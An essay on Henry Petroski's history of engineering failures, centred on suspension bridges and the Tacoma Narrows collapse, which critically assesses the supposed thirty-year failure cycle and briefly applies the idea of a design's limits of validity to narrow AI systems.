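# Large-scale engineering failures that designers did not foresee: Henry Petroski's history and what it implies for narrow AI systems

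## Petroski's account of why successful designs lead to failures

Henry Petroski (1942–2023) was an American engineer and historian who wrote about why bridges, buildings and machines fail. From 1975 to 1980 he led a group at Argonne National Laboratory that worked on cracks in the pipes and pressure vessels of nuclear plants. That work introduced him to historical case studies of failure, as he told Weingardt for *America’s Poet Laureate of Technology* (2006). Such work became scarce after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and in 1980 he moved to Duke University, where he became a professor of civil engineering and history. He published 20 books, according to Duke Today's *Henry Petroski, ‘Poet Laureate of Technology’ and Professor of Engineering and History* (2023).

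Four of those books set out his theory of failure. *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) followed a bad few years for engineers, in which an airliner crashed in Chicago, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center fell in, and two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people. Alex Groce, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who recommended Petroski to software engineers, traces Petroski's preoccupation with failure to a neighbour who asked him how the hotel accident could happen. *Design Paradigms* (1994) covers similar ground more academically, with case histories going back to antiquity. *Success Through Failure* (2006) emphasizes the danger of copying what has worked, and *To Forgive Design* (2012) focuses more on money, politics and institutions. The books overlap so much that Groce calls the first a "replaceable classic", since a reader could pick up either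 of the next two instead.

Petroski gives the core of his argument as a thought experiment in his magazine essay *Success Through Failure* (2006), which shares its title with the third book. If the *Titanic* had missed the iceberg and gone on crossing the Atlantic for years, rival companies would have copied her, then built bigger ships with lighter hulls and fewer lifeboats. Every copy would have had the same weakness, and sooner or later one would have hit an iceberg. The *Titanic*'s safe crossings would have raised people's confidence in her without making her any more likely to survive a collision.

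### Design as the anticipation of failure

Asked by HistoryNet in 2012 what engineering is, Petroski answered: "The avoidance of failure." He meant something quite procedural. An engineer who designs a suspension bridge has to list the ways in which it might credibly fail. The cables might snap, the current might undermine the piers, a ship might hit a tower, the steel might corrode. For each possibility the engineer works out how large the forces will be and compares them with what the material can bear. Petroski, in the *Reference Guide on Engineering Practice and Methods*, explains to American judges that the engineer must identify and check every one of these separately. (The guide is a chapter of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, in the edition of 2000.)

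A calculation about a bridge's cables gives no information about its piers, so the bridge's safety depends on the designers' list of ways it could fail, and more calculation will not add one that nobody thought of. Wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. Its designers may have guarded against every other way for it to fall, but in *Design as Obviating Failure*, Petroski concludes that all that matters now is that they missed this one.

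He therefore treats a design as a hypothesis, in the sense of the philosopher of science Karl Popper. The hypothesis is that the structure will stand. One collapse refutes it, but years of standing never prove it.

### A loaded beam

*Factors of safety* (2025), an engineer's blog post, begins with a weight on a wire rope, which has basically one way to fail. Most structures have several, and even a beam shows why that matters.

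A deep, thin steel beam rests on a support at each end, with a hoist hanging from the middle. The hoist will lift up to 5 tonnes, which is the design load. (The figures are invented and leave out the beam's own weight, but the proportions follow ordinary beam theory.) If the beam is 4 metres long, bending makes the steel give way at 30 tonnes, and the beam twists and buckles sideways, like a ruler pressed down on its edge, at 36 tonnes. Each of these ways of failing is called a **failure mode**. The **factor of safety** is the load that causes failure divided by the design load, so this beam has a factor of 6 against bending and 7.2 against sideways buckling. Engineers say that bending governs because it has the lower factor.

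The factor of safety allows for weak batches of steel, careless workmanship and loads somewhat above the expected ones. Engineers half-jokingly call it the factor of ignorance. In *An Engineer's Alphabet*, Petroski (2011, under the letter *F*) says it has historically ranged from barely above 1 to 8 or more. The lowest values are for spacecraft, which must carry no spare weight. The highest are for structures whose behaviour engineers did not completely understand, such as the railway bridges of the mid-nineteenth century.

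A **design assumption** is a condition that designers take as true when they do the calculation, often without writing it down. An explicit assumption might be that nobody will hang more than 5 tonnes from a hoist. An implicit one can develop in a firm that has only ever built short beams, where bending governs, and has long since stopped checking for buckling. The firm now assumes that its beams do not buckle, though nobody there would say so. Petroski uses library floors to show how an assumption can stop being true over time. Designers might typically allow for 150 pounds per square foot on an upper floor, assuming that bookcases cover only about a third of it and aisles take up the rest. When the library runs out of space, it may consider compact shelving, which closes up the aisles. The assumption then no longer holds, and the load on the same floor can reach 300 pounds per square foot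 or more.

Suppose the firm now makes its beam longer but keeps the same cross-section and 5-tonne hoist. The load that would break the beam by bending falls in inverse proportion to its length, but the load that would buckle it falls faster, with the inverse square of the length.

| Length | Bending: failure load and factor | Sideways buckling: failure load and factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 30 t, factor 6 | 36 t, factor 7.2 |
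| 8 m | 15 t, factor 3 | 9 t, factor 1.8 |
| 12 m | 10 t, factor 2 | 4 t, factor 0.8 |

The two failure loads are equal at 4.8 metres. That length is the **limit of validity** of the firm's method, the longest beam for which checking only for bending gives the right answer. At 8 metres the firm is well past the limit but can't tell, because the beam holds. Its engineers calculate a factor of 3, while the real factor is 1.8. Encouraged, they go to 12 metres, where they correctly work through the same method and get a factor of 2. The beam buckles at 4 tonnes, before the hoist has reached its rated load.

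### Roebling and the failed suspension bridges

Petroski's model of an engineer who avoided this trap is John Roebling (1806–69), who emigrated from Germany to the United States and designed the Brooklyn Bridge. In the early nineteenth century, suspension bridges had a poor reputation because their light decks broke up in the wind and under marching soldiers. British engineers concluded that such bridges could not carry railways, partly because a locomotive would make the flexible deck sag and then have to climb out of the dip. When Robert Stephenson had to take a railway across the Menai Strait in Wales, he chose huge wrought-iron tubes with the trains running inside them. The tubes were very strong, but they were expensive and filled with so much smoke that many passengers carried a clean shirt to change into afterwards (Petroski, 2007).

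Roebling read the same failures as a list of things to design against. In a paper published in 1841, he reviewed several well-known collapses and ended with something of an apology, in case readers thought he wanted to discredit a type of bridge he admired. He concluded that storms were the main danger and worked out three defences. A heavy deck would not start moving easily in a gust. Girders and trusses would keep it stiff. Stays, which are straight cables running diagonally from the towers to the deck, would check any movement that still began. He worked from the record of what wind had done to earlier bridges, without a theory of how moving air acts on a deck. Engineers began routine wind-tunnel tests of decks only after 1940.

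Stephenson wrote to Roebling that "if your bridge succeeds, mine is a magnificent blunder". Roebling's Niagara Gorge bridge opened in 1855 as the first suspension bridge to carry trains. In his final report, he credited its success to "Weight, Girders, Trusses, and Stays". The Brooklyn Bridge, which his son Washington and daughter-in-law Emily completed in 1883, follows the same rules.

### The cycle

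Later engineers saw the Brooklyn Bridge as a success to improve on, and over the next half-century they dropped Roebling's defences against wind one by one. The Williamsburg Bridge of 1903 had no stays, although it kept a very deep truss. The George Washington Bridge of 1931, with a main span of 3,500 feet, opened without a stiffening truss. This did no harm, because the deck was so wide and heavy that the wind could hardly move it. But the bridge led engineers to favour slender decks, and in the later 1930s they used them on two-lane bridges in remote places, which were much narrower and lighter. Several of these moved visibly in the wind. Tacoma Narrows was the narrowest for its length, and it fell four months after it opened. The board of engineers that investigated reported that wind endangers suspension bridges with flexible decks. Roebling had published much the same conclusion a century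 earlier.

Petroski drew a general cycle from this and similar histories. He summarises it in *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs*, a chapter of *Design Paradigms*. The designers of a new type of structure have few precedents, so they work from fundamentals, take little for granted and allow generous margins. The structure stands, and others copy it. As the copies multiply, the early margins begin to look overcautious, and there are respectable reasons to trim them, since materials get stronger, theory improves and surplus steel costs money. So the later versions become longer or slimmer.

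Meanwhile, the people who knew why the safety margins were there retire. The structural engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker, whose 1977 study Petroski quotes in his 2004 *American Scientist* column, thought this loss of knowledge was decisive. In the collapses they studied, designers had provided all the strength that the accepted method prescribed, but they had forgotten the method's basis and its "limits of validity", and they extended it until a new kind of behaviour appeared. After a collapse, clients become cautious again. They avoid the discredited type of bridge, hire engineers with solid reputations and pay for something new and overdesigned, which in time becomes the next success that designers copy. Sibly and Walker also noticed that the collapses they studied came about thirty years apart.

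Sometimes the new behaviour comes from size alone. Doubling every dimension of a stone column multiplies its weight by eight but the area that carries the weight by only four, so the stress in the stone doubles. Galileo explained this in 1638, after Renaissance builders had watched scaled-up ships and obelisks break under their own weight.

The cycle fits the suspension bridges closely, but the evidence for it as a general law is weaker because Petroski mostly starts from a collapse and works backwards. A fair test would also count the designs that engineers stretched and trimmed without any accident, some of which he mentions. The Forth Bridge in Scotland, opened in 1890, had spans twice as long as any earlier bridge of its type, and the George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for suspension bridges. Both were great successes, so a large increase in span does not by itself bring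 a bridge down. Whether the designers re-examine their assumptions first seems to matter more. The Forth's engineers, who built massively, had strong reasons to re-examine theirs, because the form was unfamiliar and another Scottish railway bridge had recently blown down.

### Why better calculation does not end the cycle

Petroski did not think computers and better theory would put an end to failures. *Patterns of Failure* (2006) argues that failures persist because people still do the designing, and human nature, with its hubris and complacency, has not changed since antiquity. The ambition to build longer and cheaper structures drives progress, but it also leads designers beyond what they know. Petroski adds that some engineers would not want to eliminate failures, because a profession that never had a structural failure would be overbuilding everything and wasting resources that society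 could use elsewhere.

Better calculation can speed up the cycle. Leon Moisseiff, the consultant behind Tacoma Narrows, was responsible for the main analytical tool that let engineers calculate the forces in a suspension bridge more accurately. They used that accuracy to make bridges lighter. When engineers can analyze the failure modes they anticipated more exactly, they have a reason to cut the safety margin, but that margin also gave some unplanned protection against failure modes they had not anticipated. Petroski saw a related risk in computer-aided design, where the software takes over much of the repeated checking and the engineer no longer sees it.

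"Hubris" and "complacency" are unsatisfying as causes. They are easy to find once a bridge has fallen, and if human nature never changes, it cannot explain why one generation of engineers gets into trouble and another does not. Forgetting is a better candidate because it varies, and it is also something an organisation can work on. Petroski told Faith & Leadership that many organisations have no formal way to pass on what their older engineers know, and that younger engineers, fresh from school with the latest methods, may not take that knowledge seriously.

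By 2012, Petroski was looking for causes of failure well beyond the designer's thinking. The London Review of Books reviewer of *To Forgive Design* highlights its account of the luge track for the 2010 Winter Olympics. Whistler Mountain offered more reliable ice than lower sites nearer Vancouver, but the only space there was steeper and narrower than ideal. Officials knew that the speeds could be dangerous, and a young Georgian racer died in practice on the first day of the games. No one had forgotten an assumption, so a better memory would not have prevented his death.

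### What engineers can learn from a success

Petroski claimed that engineers learn nothing from a success except that it worked. He thought they learn from failures because a failure exposes something they had overlooked. One of his examples is Speak & Spell, an electronic spelling toy that Texas Instruments introduced in the late 1970s. Children pressed its keys so often that the plastic hinges broke from fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading. The E key broke first, and the others tended to follow in the order of how often English uses each letter. The designers, who could not have learned this from unbroken toys, replaced the keys with a flat printed sheet.

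Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. Roebling's Niagara bridge was a success, and it taught the profession a great deal because it refuted the belief that no suspension bridge could carry a train. How much engineers learn from a result depends on what they expected beforehand, so they learn little from a bridge that stands when everyone expected it to.

Ordinary successes also provide information, but only about the conditions in which they occurred. Suppose the firm with the hoists tests 300 of its 8-metre beams, each once, at 5 tonnes, and none fails. A statistician can then say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in a hundred such beams would fail at that load. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials.) The tests put no limit on the failure rate at 10 tonnes, at 12 metres or after ten years of rust, and they don't show how close the beams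 came to buckling. The firm would learn more by loading a single beam until it gave way, which would show that it buckles sideways at 9 tonnes. In the 1950s, after several de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in flight, one engineer suspected that repeated pressurisation was cracking the cabin, and confirmed it by testing a real fuselage until it failed.

A failure proves that something was wrong but not what, so its lesson is less clear than Petroski sometimes suggests. He acknowledges this when he notes that American air-crash investigators report a most likely cause, because even a well-supported explanation remains a hypothesis.

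### Component failures and interaction failures

After his father's death, Washington Roebling discovered that a dishonest supplier had put substandard wire into the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge. He left the wire in place, which reduced the bridge's factor of safety from the six his father had designed for to five. If the wire had snapped and brought down the bridge, that would have been a **component failure**, an accident caused by one part that does not meet its specification. A factor of safety is a good defence against such failures.

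Galileo describes a different kind of failure. Workmen had stored a long marble column on two supports, one under each end. Someone worried that it might crack in the middle under its own weight, and everyone agreed to add a third support there. In the version Petroski gave HistoryNet, the ground under the ends was softer, so the end supports eventually sank and the column snapped over the middle one. The marble was sound and the middle support held firm, but the added precaution caused the break because of how the supports, the ground and the marble acted on one another. This is an **interaction failure**, a harmful outcome that comes from how parts affect each other, even when each part meets its specification.

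The Kansas City hotel lies somewhere between the two. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of an upper walkway and down to a lower one, so that each walkway hung from the rods independently. During construction someone proposed replacing each long rod with two short ones, which seemed sensible because long rods are awkward to install and bend easily. The lower walkway now hung from the beams of the upper one, and the connection there had to carry the weight of both, about twice as much as before. That connection was a weak component, but it was so weak for its load because the arrangement of the other parts had changed. The structural engineers apparently raised no objection when the builders asked them about the change.

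Petroski tells such stories to show that any change can introduce a new way to fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on interactions in nuclear plants and other complex systems, but Petroski did not.

### From structures to AI

A **narrow AI system** uses machine learning or automated decision rules for one limited task, such as scoring web traffic or driving a car. "Narrow" refers only to the task, and one such system may serve millions of people at once.

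Petroski wrote mainly about structures and other physical objects, but in the guide for judges he predicted that software engineers would go through the same sequence of errors, failures and redesigns as older branches of engineering. Applying his account to AI is an inference that others have to defend. Groce takes a step towards it by noting that software testers and security specialists already work as Petroski recommends, by listing ways to fail and preventing them. Groce also notes a large difference. Software engineers routinely release products they expect to fail and repair them after users find the faults, which no bridge builder could do. MITRE's *AI Fails*, a website that collects lessons from AI failures, rests on a similar belief that sharing information about failures can prevent later ones.

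Like the beam, a system that has learned from past data works within some range of conditions, and its owners can use it outside that range without noticing, as the firm did at 8 metres. The firm could have used beam theory to find its limit of 4.8 metres, but learned models seldom have a comparable formula, so engineers have to find their limits largely by testing.

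## Bridge collapses from 1847 to 1970 and the thirty-year pattern

Much of the evidence for Petroski's cycle comes from a 1977 study by Sibly and Walker. Sean Brady (2013) writes in *The 30 year failure cycle* that they examined 143 structural accidents and picked out five in which a well-established type of bridge had failed. These bridges fell in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970, at intervals of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker thought the collapses had the same underlying cause. As designers made each type of bridge bigger, an effect that had once been too small to matter became large enough to bring the bridge down. Some of the five cases fit this explanation much better than others.

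### The Dee, the Tay and Quebec

In the 1840s British engineers often used cast-iron beams to carry railways over short gaps. Beams longer than about 30 feet were uncommon, so for wider gaps engineers joined several end to end and added wrought-iron tie rods as a precaution. The longest such bridge was Robert Stephenson's at Chester, which crossed the River Dee in spans of almost 100 feet. The government inspector who passed it in 1846 disliked the design. According to the historian James Sutherland, whom Petroski quotes in his 2004 American Scientist column, the inspector virtually admitted approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing up well. In May 1847, just after workmen had added gravel to the roadbed, the bridge collapsed under a train and five people died.

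Brady attributes the collapse to sideways buckling, which designers of shorter beams could safely ignore, as the firm with the hoists did at first. The tie rods made this worse by squeezing the beams lengthwise and bending them. An inquest and then a royal commission investigated the accident, and Stephenson escaped blame. Sutherland thinks that was fair, because many of the leading engineers of the day had misunderstood these girders in the same way.

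Engineers then turned to trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. Thomas Bouch's truss bridge over the Tay in Scotland, finished in 1878, was the longest in the world in total length, though none of its spans went beyond what others had built. In December 1879 a storm blew its highest and longest girders into the river along with a train, and nobody aboard survived. Petroski gives the number of passengers as 75. The court of inquiry blamed the cross-bracing and its fastenings, which were too weak for the gale. Bouch had assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what the bridge may have faced that night.

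Metal fatigue is a rival explanation. P. R. Lewis and K. Reynolds, whose 2002 reappraisal Petroski cites, enhanced archival photographs of the wreckage and found many broken lugs, the iron projections that held the bracing bars. The breaks suggested that the bridge had been loose and that passing trains had rocked it until the lugs cracked. The president of the court had called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". On either account, the Tay fits Sibly and Walker's description least well, because engineers already knew that wind pushes on bridges, and if the lugs had cracked before the storm, this was largely a component failure.

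The Forth Bridge popularized the cantilever bridge, in which arms reach out from the piers and support the middle of the span. The Quebec Bridge over the St Lawrence was to have a main span of 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had recommended lengthening the span by 200 feet (Griggs, 2022). In 1907 the half-built bridge collapsed, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it.

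The members that failed were huge steel columns, built up from plates, that buckled under compression. Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* quotes a comment that engineers had proved their rules on ordinary columns and then applied them to enormous ones without confirming them by experiment, which closely fits Sibly and Walker's argument. The royal commission also blamed the project's management. Cooper supervised from a distance and never visited the site, and the principal design engineer, Peter Szlapka, had no field experience to help him interpret the warning signs. So nobody on site had the experience and authority to notice that the rules were untested at this scale and stop work.

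### How the Tacoma Narrows deck became so thin

Clark Eldridge, the Washington State engineer in charge of the Tacoma Narrows project, first designed a conventional suspension bridge with trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck. He estimated the cost at $11 million. The federal Public Works Administration, which was to pay 45 per cent, made the state hire a more prominent designer, Leon Moisseiff of New York, who said he could cut the cost to $7 million. Moisseiff had consulted on the George Washington and Golden Gate bridges. But Tacoma Narrows was the first suspension bridge on which he was the chief structural engineer (Griggs, 2022, *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*).

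Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid steel girders only 8 feet deep. The deck was also very narrow, because traffic surveys justified only two lanes. Most of the figures below come from the Washington State Department of Transportation's history *1940 Narrows Bridge*.

| Bridge | Main span | Width | Span ÷ width | Depth of truss or girder | Span ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington (1931) | 3,500 ft | 106 ft | 33 | none at first | – |
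| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 ft | 90 ft | 47 | 25 ft | 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 ft | 74 ft | 31 | 11 ft | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows, Eldridge's design | 2,600 ft | 39 ft | 67 | 25 ft | 104 |
| Tacoma Narrows, as built (1940) | 2,800 ft | 39 ft | 72 | 8 ft | 350 |

For many years engineers had kept a bridge's span to no more than 150 times its depth, according to American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down*. Moisseiff more than doubled that ratio. Eldridge's bridge would have been almost as narrow for its length, so the two designs differed mainly in depth. WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* reports that engineers who have studied Eldridge's version believe it would still be standing. Moisseiff's deck was also very light, weighing less than a fifth as much per foot as the George Washington Bridge's, which weighed about 31,000 pounds per foot.

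Moisseiff had respectable reasons for the thin deck, based on deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan had developed and Moisseiff had applied to American suspension bridges. The older method assumed the cable kept its shape when traffic crossed, whereas deflection theory accounts for how the cable and deck move together. A cable that already carries a heavy deck is taut, so a few cars hardly change its curve. The heavier the deck is compared with the traffic, the less stiffening it needs. At Tacoma, the bridge's own weight accounted for about six-sevenths of the stress in the cables.

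A flatter cable is also under more tension. If a cable carries a weight *w* per foot over a span *L* and sags by *d* in the middle, its horizontal tension is *wL*²/(8*d*). Moisseiff made the sag one-twelfth of the span, while designers of wider bridges generally used between a seventh and a tenth. For the same weight and span, Moisseiff's ratio gives at least a fifth more tension than theirs.

This works for loads that stay still or change slowly, and Moisseiff treated wind as such a load, a steady push from the side. He designed the bridge for winds of 120 miles per hour, according to *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku, 2018). The force of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so the 42-mile-per-hour wind in which the bridge fell pushed on it with only about an eighth of the force he had allowed for.

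Three engineers reviewed the design for the state in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses and said they had full confidence in Moisseiff. They acknowledged that no bridge of that length had been built so narrow, but thought the only limit was how far the deck could swing sideways before drivers became uncomfortable. They thought the span could be considerably longer at the same width. A fourth reviewer, T. L. Condon, recommended widening the bridge, though he admitted he was not qualified to check a long suspension bridge. The state kept Moisseiff's width.

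### Who could have known

Wind wrecked or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, by the Washington State Department of Transportation's count. The best designers of the 1930s blamed the early failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed the old cases in an engineering magazine and wrote that the dangers were not new and "had simply been forgotten".

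*The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the report of the federal board of investigation, gives a slightly different explanation. The board wrote that wind had destroyed much lighter and shorter bridges, but that engineers had not realised it would affect one of this size. On that view, the profession knew about the earlier failures but thought they were no longer relevant. One board member, Othmar Ammann, had designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which had similar solid girders and was also moving in the wind.

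Sibly and Walker listed other bridges that moved, including the Golden Gate, which undulated slightly, and the Thousand Islands Bridge, where the undulations were potentially destructive. The designer David Steinman had met similar trouble on two of his own bridges and partly cured it with clamps and wire ropes, according to Invention & Technology's *A Bridge That Didn’t Collapse*. When the toll authority asked Moisseiff about Tacoma, he replied that he had seen similar but smaller movements at Deer Isle in Maine and on the Bronx-Whitestone, but he apparently had no remedy to suggest.

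Contractors noticed the Tacoma deck moving while they were still laying it. David Glenn, the Public Works Administration's field engineer, refused to approve the finished bridge because of what he called design faults, but his superiors overruled him. The bridge opened on 1 July 1940. The public named it Galloping Gertie, and drivers came for the ride, watching cars ahead of them disappear behind the waves in the road. The bridge authority asked Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to find a way to stop the movement. Workers tied the side spans to concrete blocks with cables, which snapped in the first windstorm. Farquharson then tested a model in a wind tunnel and recommended rounded fairings along the girders. The authority had ordered the steel for them when the bridge fell.

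Even Eldridge, who had objected to Moisseiff's design, told a newspaper that the bouncing was harmless. He said that temperature changes could raise or lower the middle of the bridge by 10 feet or more and that the design allowed for this, so a four-foot bounce put no great strain on it. This was static reasoning again, because a bridge changes shape slowly with temperature and then stops, while a bouncing deck can keep gaining energy from the wind.

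Many people knew that the bridge moved, and some thought it badly designed, but Griggs concludes that no one believed it was unsafe. By the mid-1930s, aircraft engineers had a mathematical theory of how thin wings could start to shake themselves apart in flight. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, traces how bridge engineers later built on that theory. They could not copy the wing formulas, because air follows the surface of a thin wing smoothly but breaks away from a blunt bridge deck. Instead, they had to measure the forces on models of each deck.

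### Why the deck twisted

Early on 7 November 1940 the wind at the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was blowing at 38 miles per hour, and the deck was rising and falling in waves about 38 times a minute. By ten o'clock the wind had reached 42 miles per hour. Around then, the two halves of the main span suddenly began twisting in opposite directions, 12 to 14 times a minute, tilting the roadway by up to 45 degrees each way. Soon after eleven a 600-foot section fell into the water, and most of the rest of the main span followed. Three people caught on the bridge had crawled to safety, and the only death was a dog in an abandoned car.

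Physics textbooks long used the collapse as an example of resonance, which builds up when an outside force pushes in time with an object's natural rhythm, as a parent pushes a child on a swing. Wind flowing past a blunt object sheds vortices, or swirls of air, alternately from its top and bottom, and these could supply the rhythmic push. Their frequency is

*f* = *S* × *U* ÷ *D*,

where *U* is the speed of the wind, *D* is the depth of the object and *S* is a number that depends on its shape. For the Tacoma deck, *S* was about 0.11. A wind of 42 miles per hour is 61.6 feet per second, so with girders 8 feet deep the formula gives about 0.85 vortex cycles per second, which engineers usually round to 1. The deck was twisting only about 0.2 times per second. Someone who pushes a swing every 1.2 seconds, when it takes 5 seconds to go back and forth, will not make it go higher.

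In *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks*, Billah and Scanlan (1991) made this mismatch central to their case against the textbook account. Resonance may still explain the gentler bouncing earlier that morning. Song, Kim and colleagues (2022) simulated the air and the moving deck together in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. In their simulation, vortices formed at close to one of the deck's natural up-and-down frequencies, and the deck bounced in waves like those that witnesses had recorded. It then began to twist at 0.19 cycles per second, very near the real figure, although the ordinary vortex frequency was still several times higher.

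The twisting was **flutter**, a motion that draws its energy from a steady wind by changing how the air flows. If the windward edge of the deck tips up a little, the air breaks away from that edge and rolls into a large vortex on top of the deck. Pressure inside the vortex is low, so it pulls the edge up further. By the time the vortex drifts to the far half of the deck, the deck is swinging back, and the vortex pulls the rising far edge up too. When the deck tips the other way, the same thing happens underneath. At each stage the wind pulls the deck in the direction it is already moving, so each swing can be larger than the last.

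The deck's own movement sets the timing, so Billah and Scanlan called the motion self-excited. Green and Unruh (2006), in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, compare it to a flute, where a steady breath produces a note without any rhythmic push from outside.

A simple equation, of the kind that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches, makes the difference from resonance clear. If θ is the angle of twist, then

θ″ + (*b* − *a*)θ′ + ω²θ = 0.

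θ′ is how fast the angle is changing and θ″ is its acceleration. The number ω sets the bridge's natural rhythm, *b* is its damping, which drains energy from the motion, and *a* is the energy-feeding effect of the wind, which increases with wind speed. The right-hand side is zero, whereas resonance would require a rhythmic outside force there. Any twist dies away while *b* is larger than *a*, but once *a* is larger, the swings grow exponentially at a rate of (*a* − *b*)/2. If each swing were 5 per cent larger than the one before, a deck that took 5 seconds per swing would double its twist in about 70 seconds.

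This starts at a wind speed of about four times the deck's width multiplied by its twisting frequency, according to earlier work cited by Song and colleagues, whose own simulations agreed closely. For a 39-foot deck twisting 0.2 times a second, that is about 21 miles per hour, half the speed of the wind that morning.

But the bridge had sometimes stood motionless in winds of up to 35 miles per hour, so it is still unclear what set off the twisting on 7 November. The federal board thought a clamp at the middle of the north cable had slipped, which left the cable in two unequal parts and let the deck twist. Some mathematicians have proposed a purely structural trigger. In their models, once the up-and-down motion has enough energy, some of that energy suddenly passes into twisting, even with no wind.

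Song and colleagues tested this in simulations. The twisting stopped growing when they switched off the wind partway through, and the deck still twisted when they prevented it from moving up and down. In the full simulation, twisting began when the vertical motion had only about a hundredth of the energy that the structural explanation required. However, they left out the bridge's own damping and did not model a slipping clamp. Their results are good evidence that wind could drive the twisting without a structural trigger, but they do not establish what happened at ten o'clock.

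If the clamp did slip, a component failure may have started the twisting, but the collapse as a whole was still an interaction failure. The board judged that the materials and workmanship were of high quality and found that the bridge could safely resist the static forces designers usually considered. It doubted that extra stays would have made up for such a flexible deck.

### The box girders of 1970

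In the 1960s many designers adopted the steel box girder, a hollow beam made of thin plates. The bridge at Milford Haven in Wales, designed with a main span of 700 feet, collapsed during construction in 1970 and killed four people. A few months later the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, another box girder, also collapsed during construction and killed 35 (Firth, *Learning from history*).

Thin plates buckle easily if they are not quite flat, and welding leaves stresses in the steel before it carries a load. Brady attributes both collapses to buckling from these causes. Designers could ignore such small imperfections in stockier steelwork, but not in thin plates under heavy compression. After the accidents, a British government committee under the physicist Alec Merrison drew up much stricter rules for designing and checking box girders.

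### Is there a thirty-year cycle?

Sibly and Walker blamed the collapses on "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". They also suggested that thirty years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between one generation of engineers and the next, which could explain the timing. But they allowed that the interval might be a coincidence and, as Brady notes, offered it as a point for discussion more than as a serious observation.

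Sibly and Walker were right to be cautious, because they chose the cases. Sibly's doctoral thesis was mainly about failures in which engineers extended an existing method to a new situation, and with 143 accidents to choose from, a regular sequence is not hard to find. If thirty notable collapses happened at random over 150 years, each would have about a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another between 27 and 33 years later, provided the record ran long enough. Someone free to start from any of the half-dozen collapses in the first thirty years would more likely than not find a chain of five. Sibly and Walker had less freedom than this, since each of their dates marks a famous failure of a different type of bridge, but four similar gaps are still weak evidence of a law.

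The proposed explanation does not fit the dates well either. If a generation of engineers has to forget why a design works, each type of bridge should last about thirty years before it fails. Cantilever bridges went only 17 years from the opening of the Forth Bridge to the Quebec collapse. Firth describes box girders as a relatively new technology when they failed in 1970, so the people who had developed them were mostly still at work. Suspension bridges went 57 years from the opening of the Brooklyn Bridge to Tacoma Narrows. The thirty-year gaps are between failures of different types, and it is hard to see why forgetting about cantilevers would affect when a suspension bridge falls.

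Other major failures also fall outside the sequence. The Niagara-Clifton suspension bridge blew down in 1889, ten years after the Tay Bridge collapsed. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses an American database in which recorded failures peaked in 1993, the year of great floods on the Mississippi and Missouri, at almost twice the number in any other year. A count of all bridge failures would therefore be a better measure of flooding than of whether designers had forgotten anything.

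### Petroski's forecast

In 1993 Petroski predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail in or around 2000, as the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported at the time. This forecast tests the thirty-year pattern better than a list of past cases does. On a cable-stayed bridge, straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck. Engineers first intended these bridges for spans of up to about 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet, and cables on several bridges had begun to vibrate unexpectedly. Petroski thought this resembled the state of suspension bridges in the years before the Tacoma Narrows collapse.

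No large cable-stayed bridge collapsed around 2000. Petroski suggested instead that London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that closed because it swayed, might count as that generation's failure. In August 2007, a day after a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed, he told Grayson (2007), for *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, that 2007 "might still be in the range", though he had not yet studied the accident. He later excluded Minneapolis because the cause was undersized connecting plates, not a new kind of behaviour. That was consistent with Sibly and Walker's idea, but if the forecast date can move by seven years and the bridge need not collapse, almost any decade will contain an event that fits.

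Part of the Morandi Bridge in Genoa, a cable-stayed bridge, collapsed in 2018 and killed 43 people, but this gives little support to the forecast. The bridge dated from the 1960s, and Jones, in *Learning from the Genoa bridge collapse*, treats the collapse as a reminder of the risks of deterioration and heavier loads. The bridge's design was also unusual. Research Outreach explains that cable-stayed bridges normally have dozens of visible steel cables, which the designer, Riccardo Morandi, wanted to avoid. He used only a few stays and encased them in concrete, and investigators later found that the steel inside had corroded. The loss of Baltimore's Key Bridge in 2024 does not bear on the cycle, because a container ship hit it.

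In 2004 Petroski wrote that the hypothesis would face another test around 2030, "if not sooner". In his 2006 article for the steel institute AISC, he still thought the cable-stayed bridge a likely candidate for the next failure. One collapse near that date would do little to confirm the cycle unless someone had specified beforehand which bridge types and causes would count.

### The stronger claim

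Sibly and Walker's account of how these bridges failed does not depend on the failures being thirty years apart. It would be just as useful if the gaps had been 5, 60, 12 and 46 years. It is also supported by the German engineer Joachim Scheer's survey of a large number of bridge failures, published in a book that happypontist reviews in *Failed Bridges* (2010). Scheer found hardly any failures that more detailed calculation would have prevented. In the cases he studied, either engineers had never considered a possibility, or someone had done something that looked very rash in hindsight.

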